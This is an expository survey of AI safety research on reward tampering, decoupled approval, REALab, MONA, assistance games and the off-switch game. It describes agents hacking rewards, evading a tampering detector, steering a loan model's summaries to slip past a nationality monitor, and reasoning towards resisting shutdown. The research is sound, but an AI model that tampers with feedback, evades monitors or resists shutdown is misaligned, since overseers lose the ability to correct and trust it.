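Σ over k of π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s) = ∇ Σ over k of π(k | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

The corruption therefore acts like a constant added to every score. It pushes all the actions up equally, and because their probabilities must sum to one, it cancels on average. If the agent instead asks about the action it carries out, the corruption varies with the action being judged, so the average no longer splits and the corruption doesn't cancel.

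Uesato and colleagues use a test case with two actions that also fits the house robot. Suppose vacuuming has a true approval of 1 and showering has 0, but showering adds 10 to any score the robot receives. The robot chooses each action half the time.

| Action carried out | Action judged | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Vacuum | 1 |
| Vacuum | Shower | 0 |
| Shower | Vacuum | 11 |
| Shower | Shower | 10 |

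With ordinary approval, only the first and last rows occur, so vacuuming scores 1 and showering scores 10. With decoupled approval, all four rows are equally likely, so vacuuming averages (1 + 11)/2 = 6 and showering averages (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Both averages are too high, but they differ by 1, which is correct. If the robot showered 90 percent of the time, the averages would be 10 and 9, which still differ by 1.

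We can also calculate the updates. Let a single parameter θ control the probability of vacuuming, so that at even odds the gradient is 0.5 when the robot judges vacuuming and −0.5 when it judges showering. The expected update with ordinary approval is

½ · (1 × 0.5) + ½ · (10 × −0.5) = −2.25

which pushes the robot towards the shower. With decoupled approval, it is

¼ · (1 × 0.5 + 0 × −0.5 + 11 × 0.5 + 10 × −0.5) = 0.25

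This is exactly what the robot would get from uncorrupted approval. However, the corruption cancels only on average, so severe corruption makes learning noisier. A step on which the robot showers and asks about showering gives an update of −5, 20 times as large as the average and in the wrong direction.

A sensor that reads 1 whenever the robot is in the shower isn't additive, because it replaces the score instead of shifting it. But the same algebra shows that it does little harm here. Readings of 1 for every question cancel on average, so the robot learns nothing from its time in the shower. As long as it sometimes leaves, it still learns correctly from the readings it gets elsewhere.

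The expected update doesn't depend on which action the agent carries out, so the agent can't steer its own learning as it can in a riggable process. Unlike a CR agent, it also doesn't need a prior over kinds of corruption. But the No Free Lunch theorem still applies, because query-independence is an assumption about the corruption, and designers have to justify that assumption on other grounds.

### Independent draws can still be correlated

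Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which here keeps a running estimate of the approval for each action. Drawing the two actions independently is not enough for this algorithm. When the estimates favour showering, the robot both showers and asks about showering more often. Questions about showering therefore tend to coincide with the extra 10 in the scores more often than questions about vacuuming do. The two draws are independent at any given moment, but they are correlated over the whole of training because they share a changing policy.

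The remedy is to make larger updates for actions that the agent rarely asks about. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval. In the two-action example, they ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates. The corrected version favoured the right action on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval did so in none.

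They then randomly generated 1,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. They counted an agent as successful if it collected over 80 percent of the true reward its approver could have collected. The decoupled policy gradient agent succeeded in all 1,000 environments, while the ordinary approval agent succeeded in 35 percent.

### Feedback made of blocks

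A standard simulator delivers rewards through a channel that the agent can't touch, so it can't show whether an agent would tamper with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform that removes this protection. All feedback passes through registers, which are physical objects inside the simulated world. The main kind is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them along one axis represents the current score. Moving one block makes the next reading wrong, and moving the other makes that reading and all later ones wrong.

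In the main task, the agent walks around a room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues compared several agents and counted an episode as tampering if the reading from the blocks ever differed from the intended value by more than 10.

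| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximiser | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward-maximiser with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
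| Reward-maximiser with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The reward-maximiser ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. The agents with ordinary approval mostly gathered apples, but picked up or threw blocks they passed along the way. The decoupled agents generally left the blocks alone. The 6 percent for the agent with a secure channel probably comes from accidental collisions, since that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks.

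Most of the improvement came from switching from reward to myopic approval, before any decoupling. The approval scores came from a neural network already trained on secure rewards, so they effectively encoded a solution to the task. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half with Q-learning and by two-thirds with policy gradients. Its effect on true reward is less certain, because the two policy gradient agents differ by only 0.3, and with two training runs per agent, that difference could easily be due to chance.

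The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering, and it caught every tampering episode by a reward-maximiser it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against this detector learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each one a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on anybody recognising tampering, and the approver in this experiment didn't try to discourage it.

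Decoupling made no visible difference in a second task, where agents had to collect some objects and avoid others. In this task the approver did penalise tampering, and every approval agent, decoupled or not, tampered in at most 3 percent of episodes. The reward-maximiser tampered in 68 percent.

All these agents needed far more feedback than any person could give, because training took roughly 100 million steps. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned an Atari game from under 15 minutes of human feedback, but those methods weren't decoupled. Decoupling may also make the supervisor's job harder, because they have to judge an action the agent didn't take and imagine what would have followed.

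### When the corruption depends on the question

Query-independence fails if an action raises the score only for questions about that same action. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising, and they accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

Suppose that whenever the robot showers, it displays the claim that showers keep it in good repair. While the claim is visible, the owner adds 10 to the score for showering but judges vacuuming as before. Let q be the probability that the robot showers. The owner always gives a score of 1 when asked about vacuuming, but when asked about showering gives 10 with probability q and 0 otherwise, for an average of 10q. If q is 0.5, showering averages 5 and the robot learns to shower, but if q is below 0.1, showering averages less than 1 and the robot learns to vacuum.

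Decoupling therefore still gives some protection if the robot rarely showers to begin with. Uesato and colleagues suggest a weaker guarantee might hold when self-aggrandising actions are sufficiently unlikely at each step. They suspect the rarity of such actions helped in REALab, where the blocks don't strictly satisfy the assumption either.

Decoupled approval removes the reward for causing an error, but it cannot correct an error the supervisor already believes. If the owner goes on believing the message, showering scores 10 whatever the robot is doing when it asks, so drawing the two actions independently makes no difference. The same is true if the owner was wrong about showers from the start, because the method assumes that the supervisor's uncorrupted approval is accurate.

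The theory is also incomplete, because the convergence proof for Q-learning covers only agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action. It does not cover neural networks, which generalise from one state to another, so a network that learned not to tamper in well-designed training might still tamper in a new situation.

### Short horizons and far-sighted approval

In REALab, the agents with ordinary approval picked up blocks that they happened to pass, but they didn't go looking for them. A myopic agent has no reason to create an opportunity to tamper later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build on this part of the idea. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and its agent chooses the action that maximises

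r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent learns only from the current step, so any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's judgement.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, where two or more steps together earn an undeserved reward that none would earn alone. Unlike decoupled approval, it scores the action the agent carries out. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to show that the agent has no motive to control later states or rewards. The agent can still have a motive to deceive the overseer about the current step.

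They tested MONA in three settings, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards for each step, but ordinary training also credited the first step with what happened later.

In the first setting, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting, it tested only a list that was already in order and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on independent tests. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.)

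In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality. The model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

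The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both boxes in. Ordinary training produced this behaviour, but training with MONA didn't. MONA training also removed the behaviour from a policy that always blocked the camera at the start, which suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the trick.

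The source of the approval mattered a great deal. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model, one that was no longer learning, make the decision from each summary, and they used the resulting score as approval for the summary. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, since a separate model completes the task. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the frozen model followed the hints. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer, and must not depend on how the plan turned out. If the overseer bases approval entirely on real outcomes, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

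This restriction limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In theory, MONA still finds the best policy if the overseer's foresight is perfect. In Camera Dropbox, however, adding noise to the overseer's estimates made the myopic agent fail more often. Letting the agent look further ahead restored its performance, but looking too far ahead brought back the hacking. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, as they intended it for much more capable ones.

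MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Multi-step hacks may still occur too, because an agent might happen to take the first step of one if that step earns approval for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model trained myopically may still learn to pursue long-term goals of its own.

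There is little independent evidence. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published comparison between ordinary training and MONA using the original project's released data. Agents given ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. This check confirms the reported numbers but doesn't repeat the training at full scale.

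Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of hacking, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't show whether a learned overseer can prevent a competent agent from hacking.

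## The view that the agent should learn from a human in an assistance game

Decoupled approval and MONA depend on a supervisor who scores the agent's actions. In an assistance game, the agent sees no scores and works alongside a person who knows the goal, which it has to infer from what the person does. Advocates argue that such an agent has no reason to tamper with the evidence, because its success depends on the goal itself rather than on any measurement of it. The argument holds in a simple game with one decision and a sensible human, but it is much weaker when the agent misreads the person or has a poor model of how they behave.

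### A goal that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game as a tuple:

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states and T is the transition function, as in a CRMDP, except that the next state depends on both the human's action, from A^H, and the robot's, from A^R. Θ is the set of possible goals, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward under goal θ. P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and goal, and γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards.

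At the start of the game, a state and a goal are drawn at random. The human and the robot both know the probabilities, but only the human learns the goal. At every step, both see the state, choose an action and see what the other chose. They share a reward that the robot never observes, so the reward function R under the actual goal corresponds to the hidden utility.

A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may watch people in the morning and learn that they want coffee. It should then help them get coffee rather than seek coffee for itself. The method also assumes that people act as though the robot weren't there. In an assistance game, the human benefits from what the robot learns and so has a reason to teach it.

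One of the paper's examples shows how a human can benefit from teaching the robot. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.52 and that the robot initially thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each would be worth only 1. The robot infers a preference for paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8, although 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the human instead makes one of each to show that they value the two almost equally, the robot makes 50 of each. The human's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more. Making one of each is the better choice for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

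*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) argues for assistance games over methods that learn a reward function before acting on it. The difference matters when a robot can do something useful before it knows the whole goal. Suppose the owner is out and wants either cake or toast, both of which need dough. A robot that must finish learning before it acts will wait, whereas a robot in an assistance game can make the dough now and ask later which one the owner wants. It also has no reason to ask a question whose answer wouldn't change what it does.

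Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive that arises when developers train a model on people's ratings. Such a model can earn a higher rating by misleading the rater, but the assistant in an assistance game does well only by advancing the user's goal. That goal is drawn at random before the assistant acts, so the assistant can learn it but can't change it, even by misleading the user. Unlike the unconstrained agent in value reinforcement learning, an assistant with a correct model of its user and its sensors would know that a reading it had faked was no evidence about the goal.

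### When uncertainty makes a robot defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this reasoning to a robot that a human may want to stop. The robot can switch itself off, bypass the human and act at once, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, but the robot doesn't know U. Switching off is worth 0.

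Suppose the house robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. Throwing them out is worth 10 if they are rubbish and −20 if they matter to the owner. The robot assigns an 80 percent probability to the papers being rubbish, so throwing them out immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot instead lets the owner decide, and the owner always decides correctly, it throws the papers out only if they are rubbish. That is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, which is 4 more than acting immediately.

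This gain is the robot's incentive to defer, Δ. If π(U) is the probability that the owner lets an action of value U go ahead, then

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

If the owner never errs, Δ can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. But the owner's choice has to depend on U. If the owner pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than both of the other options.

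If the owner makes mistakes, the result depends on how confident the robot is. The table covers the case where the owner errs at the same rate whether or not the papers matter.

| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an owner who never errs | Robot waits if the owner's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
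| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

At 50 percent confidence, the robot's alternative to waiting is to switch itself off. At 100 percent, it gains nothing by waiting even if the owner is perfect, and it strictly prefers to act if the owner might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think acting without waiting is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool knows what it should do, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

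They also model an owner who errs less often when more is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means a less reliable owner. In the 80 percent case, waiting is worth about 5.4 if β is 10, so the robot defers. If β is 20, waiting is worth about 3.9 and the robot throws the papers out. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

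Here π′(U) is how steeply the owner's willingness to proceed rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that the owner overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty is a reason to defer only to the extent that the owner's choices follow their interests. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

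A robot that is overconfident about the human's utility is hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that excess uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers often write down a reward function, and an agent can treat that as evidence too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests the robot on maps with only grass and dirt, so her reward function gives no sensible value to lava. A robot that takes the function literally may later drive through lava.

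Their remedy is to read the function in the context of the maps Alice had in mind. A reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each terrain. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w* the weights she really wants, and M̃ the training environment. The model assumes that she tends to write weights that produce good behaviour there:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w* · φ̃)

φ̃ is the average of the features that a robot would produce in M̃ by following w̃, and β now measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

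P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

The term Z̃(w) sums exp(β · w · φ̃) over every reward function Alice could have written. Without it, the formula would favour weights that make all behaviour look good.

The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero. This entry multiplies the lava weight in w*, so Alice's function is equally probable whatever that weight is. The robot therefore learns a lot about grass but nothing about lava, and it can tell which of the two it has learned about.

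How the robot acts on this uncertainty matters as much as having it. Suppose it thinks that crossing a lava tile is worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, and that a detour is worth −1. The expected value of crossing is 0, so a CR agent with these beliefs would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of several weightings sampled from its beliefs. The worst case here is −10, so the robot takes the detour.

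They tested this on grid maps with about 5 percent lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, and it avoided the lava far more reliably than a robot that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed during training, but on some new tiles only one sensor's readings matched the target. The literal robot sometimes headed for those tiles, while the other robot went to a target that matched on both sensors. The method also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per tile and no lava feature. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each tile as grass, dirt or target and Alice's reward depended on the labels. The literal robot could head for lava that the classifier had mislabelled as the target. The other robot had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that would explain behaviour planned from the labels,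 and estimate how uncertain to be about that sum. This was harder because the labels are not a weighted sum of the measurements.

A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask Alice instead. Their model covers only weighted sums of features and assumes her mistakes are random rather than systematic. The training environment in effect serves as a set of safe states, so if grease on the lens had misled Alice during testing, the robot would treat the resulting behaviour as good.

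### A robot that misreads its owner

Everitt and colleagues report that AI safety researchers disagreed, in informal discussions at conferences, about whether corruption can harm an agent in an assistance game. Some argued that it can't, since the agent uses its observations only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt them. Others replied that the agent observes human actions, which depend on the reward function, so it is as vulnerable to corruption as an agent that observes rewards. Example 21 of their paper shows how such an agent can fail without any incentive to tamper.

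The example has two states, which we can picture as a kitchen and a hallway. At each step, the robot can go to the kitchen, go to the hallway or wait and let its owner steer it. The owner wants it in the kitchen. When the robot waits in the hallway, the owner steers it towards the kitchen, but this works only half the time. A fault in the hallway also makes the robot see the owner steering it back towards the hallway every time. Two explanations fit what the robot observes:

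| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's preferred room | Kitchen | Hallway |
| Robot's view of the owner in the hallway | Faulty | Accurate |
| What the owner does there | Steers towards the kitchen, with 50% success | Steers towards the hallway, with 50% success |
| What the robot sees | Steering towards the hallway | Steering towards the hallway |
| How often the robot leaves the hallway | Half the time | Half the time |

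More observations in the hallway can't separate these explanations. The kitchen has no fault, but the owner's actions there don't affect whether the robot moves to the hallway, so the robot can't learn from them which room the owner prefers. All the evidence comes from the corrupt state, and the condition in Theorem 19 fails. If the robot considers faults less likely than accurate perception, it concludes that the owner prefers the hallway, stays there and suffers the maximum regret.

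Everitt and colleagues infer that a highly intelligent agent of this kind might be prone to wireheading, since it could find a state where all the evidence points to a very high reward. They also acknowledge that the example had to be much more contrived than the equivalent for a reward-maximiser, so assistance games may be less vulnerable. A spoken instruction in the kitchen would correct this robot. The example therefore shows that treating human behaviour as evidence isn't enough protection, but it doesn't show that such failures would be common.

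### After the robot has learned enough

The off-switch game assumes that the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the 80 percent case, waiting is worth 6.8 if the owner errs 10 percent of the time. Disabling the switch would be worth 8 if the robot could then find out for certain whether the papers matter.

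Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose an AI thinks one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ or U₃, is correct, and that people know which. It begins to pursue U₁ but sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, so it rules out U₁ and considers the other two equally likely. If the best compromise between U₂ and U₃ scores 4 under either, and people left to themselves would achieve 6 under the correct one, the AI prefers shutting down to pursuing the compromise. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and pursue that one. If this would score 10, the AI resists shutdown.

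An AI that foresees this learning has a reason to resist even while it is still uncertain. Arbital considers making the AI believe that it can't learn the correct utility function by watching people. The AI's original reason to defer was that people's behaviour reflects this function. The belief undermines that reason, because if their behaviour does reflect the function, the AI can learn it by watching them.

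The best reply is that, in this example, resistance gives people a better outcome by their own standards, 10 instead of 6. The AI would also shut down if learning the answer reduced that value by more than 4. The objection therefore holds only if the AI will settle on the wrong utility function. Arbital agrees that if designers could specify an initial belief that reliably led to the right one, they could let the AI learn and act freely. But people want to be able to switch an AI off because they may have specified it badly, and the AI's uncertainty doesn't protect them if they have. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and may ask, but it has no doubt about the paperclips.

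*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which errors in the reward function's parameters remove an agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the papers example, suppose a programmer mistakenly leaves out the possibility that old papers matter. The robot is then certain that clearing them is worth 10, and no number of presses can change that, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. It has to interpret each press as the owner's mistake. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that designers have verified.

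A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, but accepts that some methods are more fragile than others. This is fair, but an off switch is supposed to work when something else has gone wrong. The post examines three assumptions in the original result: one round of play, a rational human and free feedback. Small changes to these can stop the agent from deferring. In the papers example, a robot with 80 percent confidence will wait for a perfect owner unless waiting lowers utility by more than 4, but at 98 percent confidence that threshold falls to 0.4. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* nevertheless suggests that nearly corrigible behaviour might prevent the worst outcomes.

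The later paper *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines the desired behaviour directly instead of relying on the agent's uncertainty to produce it. It calls this behaviour "shutdown instructability" and shows that it implies appropriate shutdown, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

### People who act against their own preferences

An agent that infers goals from behaviour needs to know how behaviour relates to goals. Suppose Alice always chooses cake over toast. She may prefer cake and choose well, she may prefer toast and consistently choose wrongly, or she may have no preference and take cake out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so observing more of them can't show which is true.

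This is another version of the mirror world. Reversing both the reward function and the assumption about how well Alice pursues it leaves her behaviour unchanged. A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either, because "she wants whatever she chooses" and "she wants the opposite" are both very simple theories. The truth about a person, with particular biases in particular situations, is probably more complicated than either.

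The best reply is that designers know a good deal about people besides their choices. They can assume that people usually pursue what they want, and that certain biases are common. *Zero-shot assistance in sequential decision problems* describes an assistant that starts out uncertain about a person's reward function and biases. It updates its beliefs about both as it watches the person, and uses them to plan its advice. This is more flexible than assuming one fixed bias, but designers still have to decide which biases the assistant should consider.

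*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) shows that a robot's help can depend on whether it models the person correctly. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options with uncertain payoffs, and in this version the person is still learning which options they like. Over 100,000 simulated trajectories, a robot that correctly modeled how the person learned improved the results for all four suboptimal learning strategies. But a robot that assumed the person already knew the best option, apart from random slips, could do more harm than good. The people were simulated and the researchers knew exactly how each one learned, so the result supports the reply only where designers can model people well.

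### What the owner can't see

In the off-switch game, the human knows the value of the robot's proposal. In practice, the human and the robot may each know something the other doesn't, and then even a robot that shares the human's goal may have reason to act without permission.

Suppose the robot has a job to do, either mopping or drilling with equal probability, and only the robot knows which. The owner knows whether guests are coming, which is as likely as not. The robot can ask for permission only by flashing a light, which doesn't show what the job is. The table gives the value of each job to both of them, and a job left undone is worth 0.

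| Job | Guests coming | No guests |
|---|---|---|
| Mopping | 3 | −1 |
| Drilling | −5 | 3 |

If the robot always asks, the owner has to judge the two jobs together. They average −1 with guests and 1 without, so the owner agrees only when there are no guests, and the overall average is 0.5. The robot can do better by mopping without asking and flashing the light only for drilling. Mopping then averages 1. The owner knows that the light means drilling and agrees only if no guests are coming, so drilling averages 1.5. The overall average is 1.25, the best the pair can achieve. Both reason perfectly and want the same thing, yet the robot mops without permission on days when the owner would have refused.

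The robot could also gain by interfering with what the owner sees. Suppose the owner has a screen showing an empty corridor, and the robot blanks it whenever the light refers to mopping. If the owner understands this code, the screen tells them which job the light refers to, so they can judge each job separately, which raises the average to 1.5. But a robot might also hide the drill because it thinks the owner would panic at the sight of it. If the robot is wrong about the owner, hiding the drill prevents an objection that could have corrected the mistake. Sharing a goal therefore doesn't remove every motive to interfere with evidence, especially when the robot doubts the owner's judgement.

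Better communication solves the first problem, since two differently coloured lights would also give an average of 1.5. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead makes deference a goal in its own right. Its agent has separate utilities for deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task, ranked so strictly that success at the task can't compensate for a failure of deference. The paper claims to prove that the agent is corrigible in one round of the partially observed off-switch game, and also claims guarantees for longer interactions. But if deference meant always asking, this ranking would make the robot with one light ask about mopping too, and the average would fall from 1.25 to 0.5.

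### Solving the game at scale

Even with a good model of the human, the best joint behaviour is hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any assistance game reduces to a single-agent decision problem with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where S is the set of world states and Θ is the set of possible goals. The robot then needs to track only the current state and its belief about the goal, not the full history. The problem is therefore much easier than most cooperative games with private information, but the number of hidden states still grows with the number of possible goals.

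Earlier experiments typically used small grids with about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* presents a method for a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to list. A set of ten candidate goals can easily omit the right one, as in Carey's objection, so a larger set makes the approach more realistic. But a large set can still omit what matters, and its size is not evidence that the agent will interpret people correctly.

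The method also makes the simplifying assumption that the human's actions depend only on the current state and the goal. *AssistanceZero* justifies this by noting that some optimal human policy has this form. Real people may behave differently. A good teacher, for instance, responds to what the learner seems to have understood. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) allows for this by letting the human's action also depend on the robot's current belief. What the robot learns from an action then depends on the human's whole policy. For example, if the human makes one paperclip and one staple, that is a useful signal only if the robot knows what the human would have made with other preferences.

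In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated interactions between a human, who sees a hidden state of the world, and an assistant, who sees only the human's actions. They measure "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair achieves and what the best joint policies would have achieved in hindsight. They give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Unlike their assistant, the robot in Example 21 fails to observe the human's actions in the hallway.

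## The view that early reward should build values and then give way to them

In an assistance game, a robot keeps learning about its owner's goal for as long as it works, so it keeps depending on evidence that could be corrupt. Potapov and Rodionov propose limiting this dependence to the start of an agent's life. People would reward the infant agent while it learned which states of the world are valuable. The adult agent would then pursue those states and partly or completely ignore later rewards. The proposal needs accurate early rewards, a way to store what the agent learns from them, and some reason to expect that the agent won't tamper with the rewards before its values have formed.

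### Attaching values to states

Potapov and Rodionov argue that even accurate rewards are unsafe to maximise. An agent rewarded for making people happy may force them to smile, or it may send high reward signals directly into its own reward channel. They propose that the agent instead work out what the rewarded situations have in common and value that. They quote a standard textbook's view that an agent estimates values only to get more reward, and argue the reverse, that the only purpose of reward is to start value learning.

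Their agent extends AIXI. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program 10 bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across these programs.

Each of these programs models the whole environment at once, so AIXI has no separate description of a clean kitchen to which it could attach a value. Potapov and Rodionov therefore divide the model into parts. A representation is a program S that can reconstruct any piece of the agent's experience, f_i, from a short description, q_i. The agent looks for the representation that minimises

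ℓ(S) + Σ over i of ℓ(q_i)

which is the length of the representation plus the lengths of all the descriptions. For example, a house robot's camera might take thousands of pictures of the kitchen. A good representation contains what they have in common, so each description only has to record the differences, such as whether the floor is dirty. These descriptions serve as generalised states, and the agent can attach values to them.

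At first, the agent maximises reward and learns Q(s, a), the total reward it expects after taking action a in state s. It then treats these estimates as fixed values. Its first representation of states will be crude, but rewriting it would break the links between states and values, so the agent keeps it and adds a second level, where each description summarises several from the level below. The first level might describe single views of a floor, while the second might describe a whole house that is ready for guests.

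In a hierarchy of values, the values on one level can serve as rewards for learning those on the next. People could then teach the agent by putting it in situations it already likes or dislikes, without sending it any rewards. Potapov and Rodionov compare this to raising children, where parents appeal to what a child already cares about. An error in the first level's values would, however, become a corrupt reward for the second. Potapov and Rodionov acknowledge that they can't prove the approach safe, and their experiments don't include the hierarchy.

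### What an infant agent cannot plan

Potapov and Rodionov argue that an infant agent, though it still pursues reward, can't form dangerous plans because it lacks the necessary model of the world. It can't decide to seize its reward channel, for example, if it has no concept of one. Potapov and Rodionov expect the agent's values to mature along with its abilities. They reject Hibbard's separate learning stage because a model of the world is never finished. For example, new people with unknown values will always be born.

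This argument covers only planned tampering. A robot can enter the shower by chance and short-circuit its sensor without knowing what a sensor is, and ordinary reinforcement learning will then train it to return for the reward.

The order in which the agent acquires concepts also matters. A reward button is a much simpler concept than human welfare, so an agent may well understand the button before it has any concept to which the right values could attach. Potapov and Rodionov say that safety should keep pace with capability, but nothing in their design ensures this.

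### A penalty that outlasts the teacher

Their main experiment tests whether an agent can retain a lesson after its teacher stops rewarding it. The agent learns with SARSA, a standard algorithm named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. After each step, it updates its estimate:

Q(s_t, a_t) ← Q(s_t, a_t) + α · [r_t + γ · Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

α again sets the size of the update, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random.

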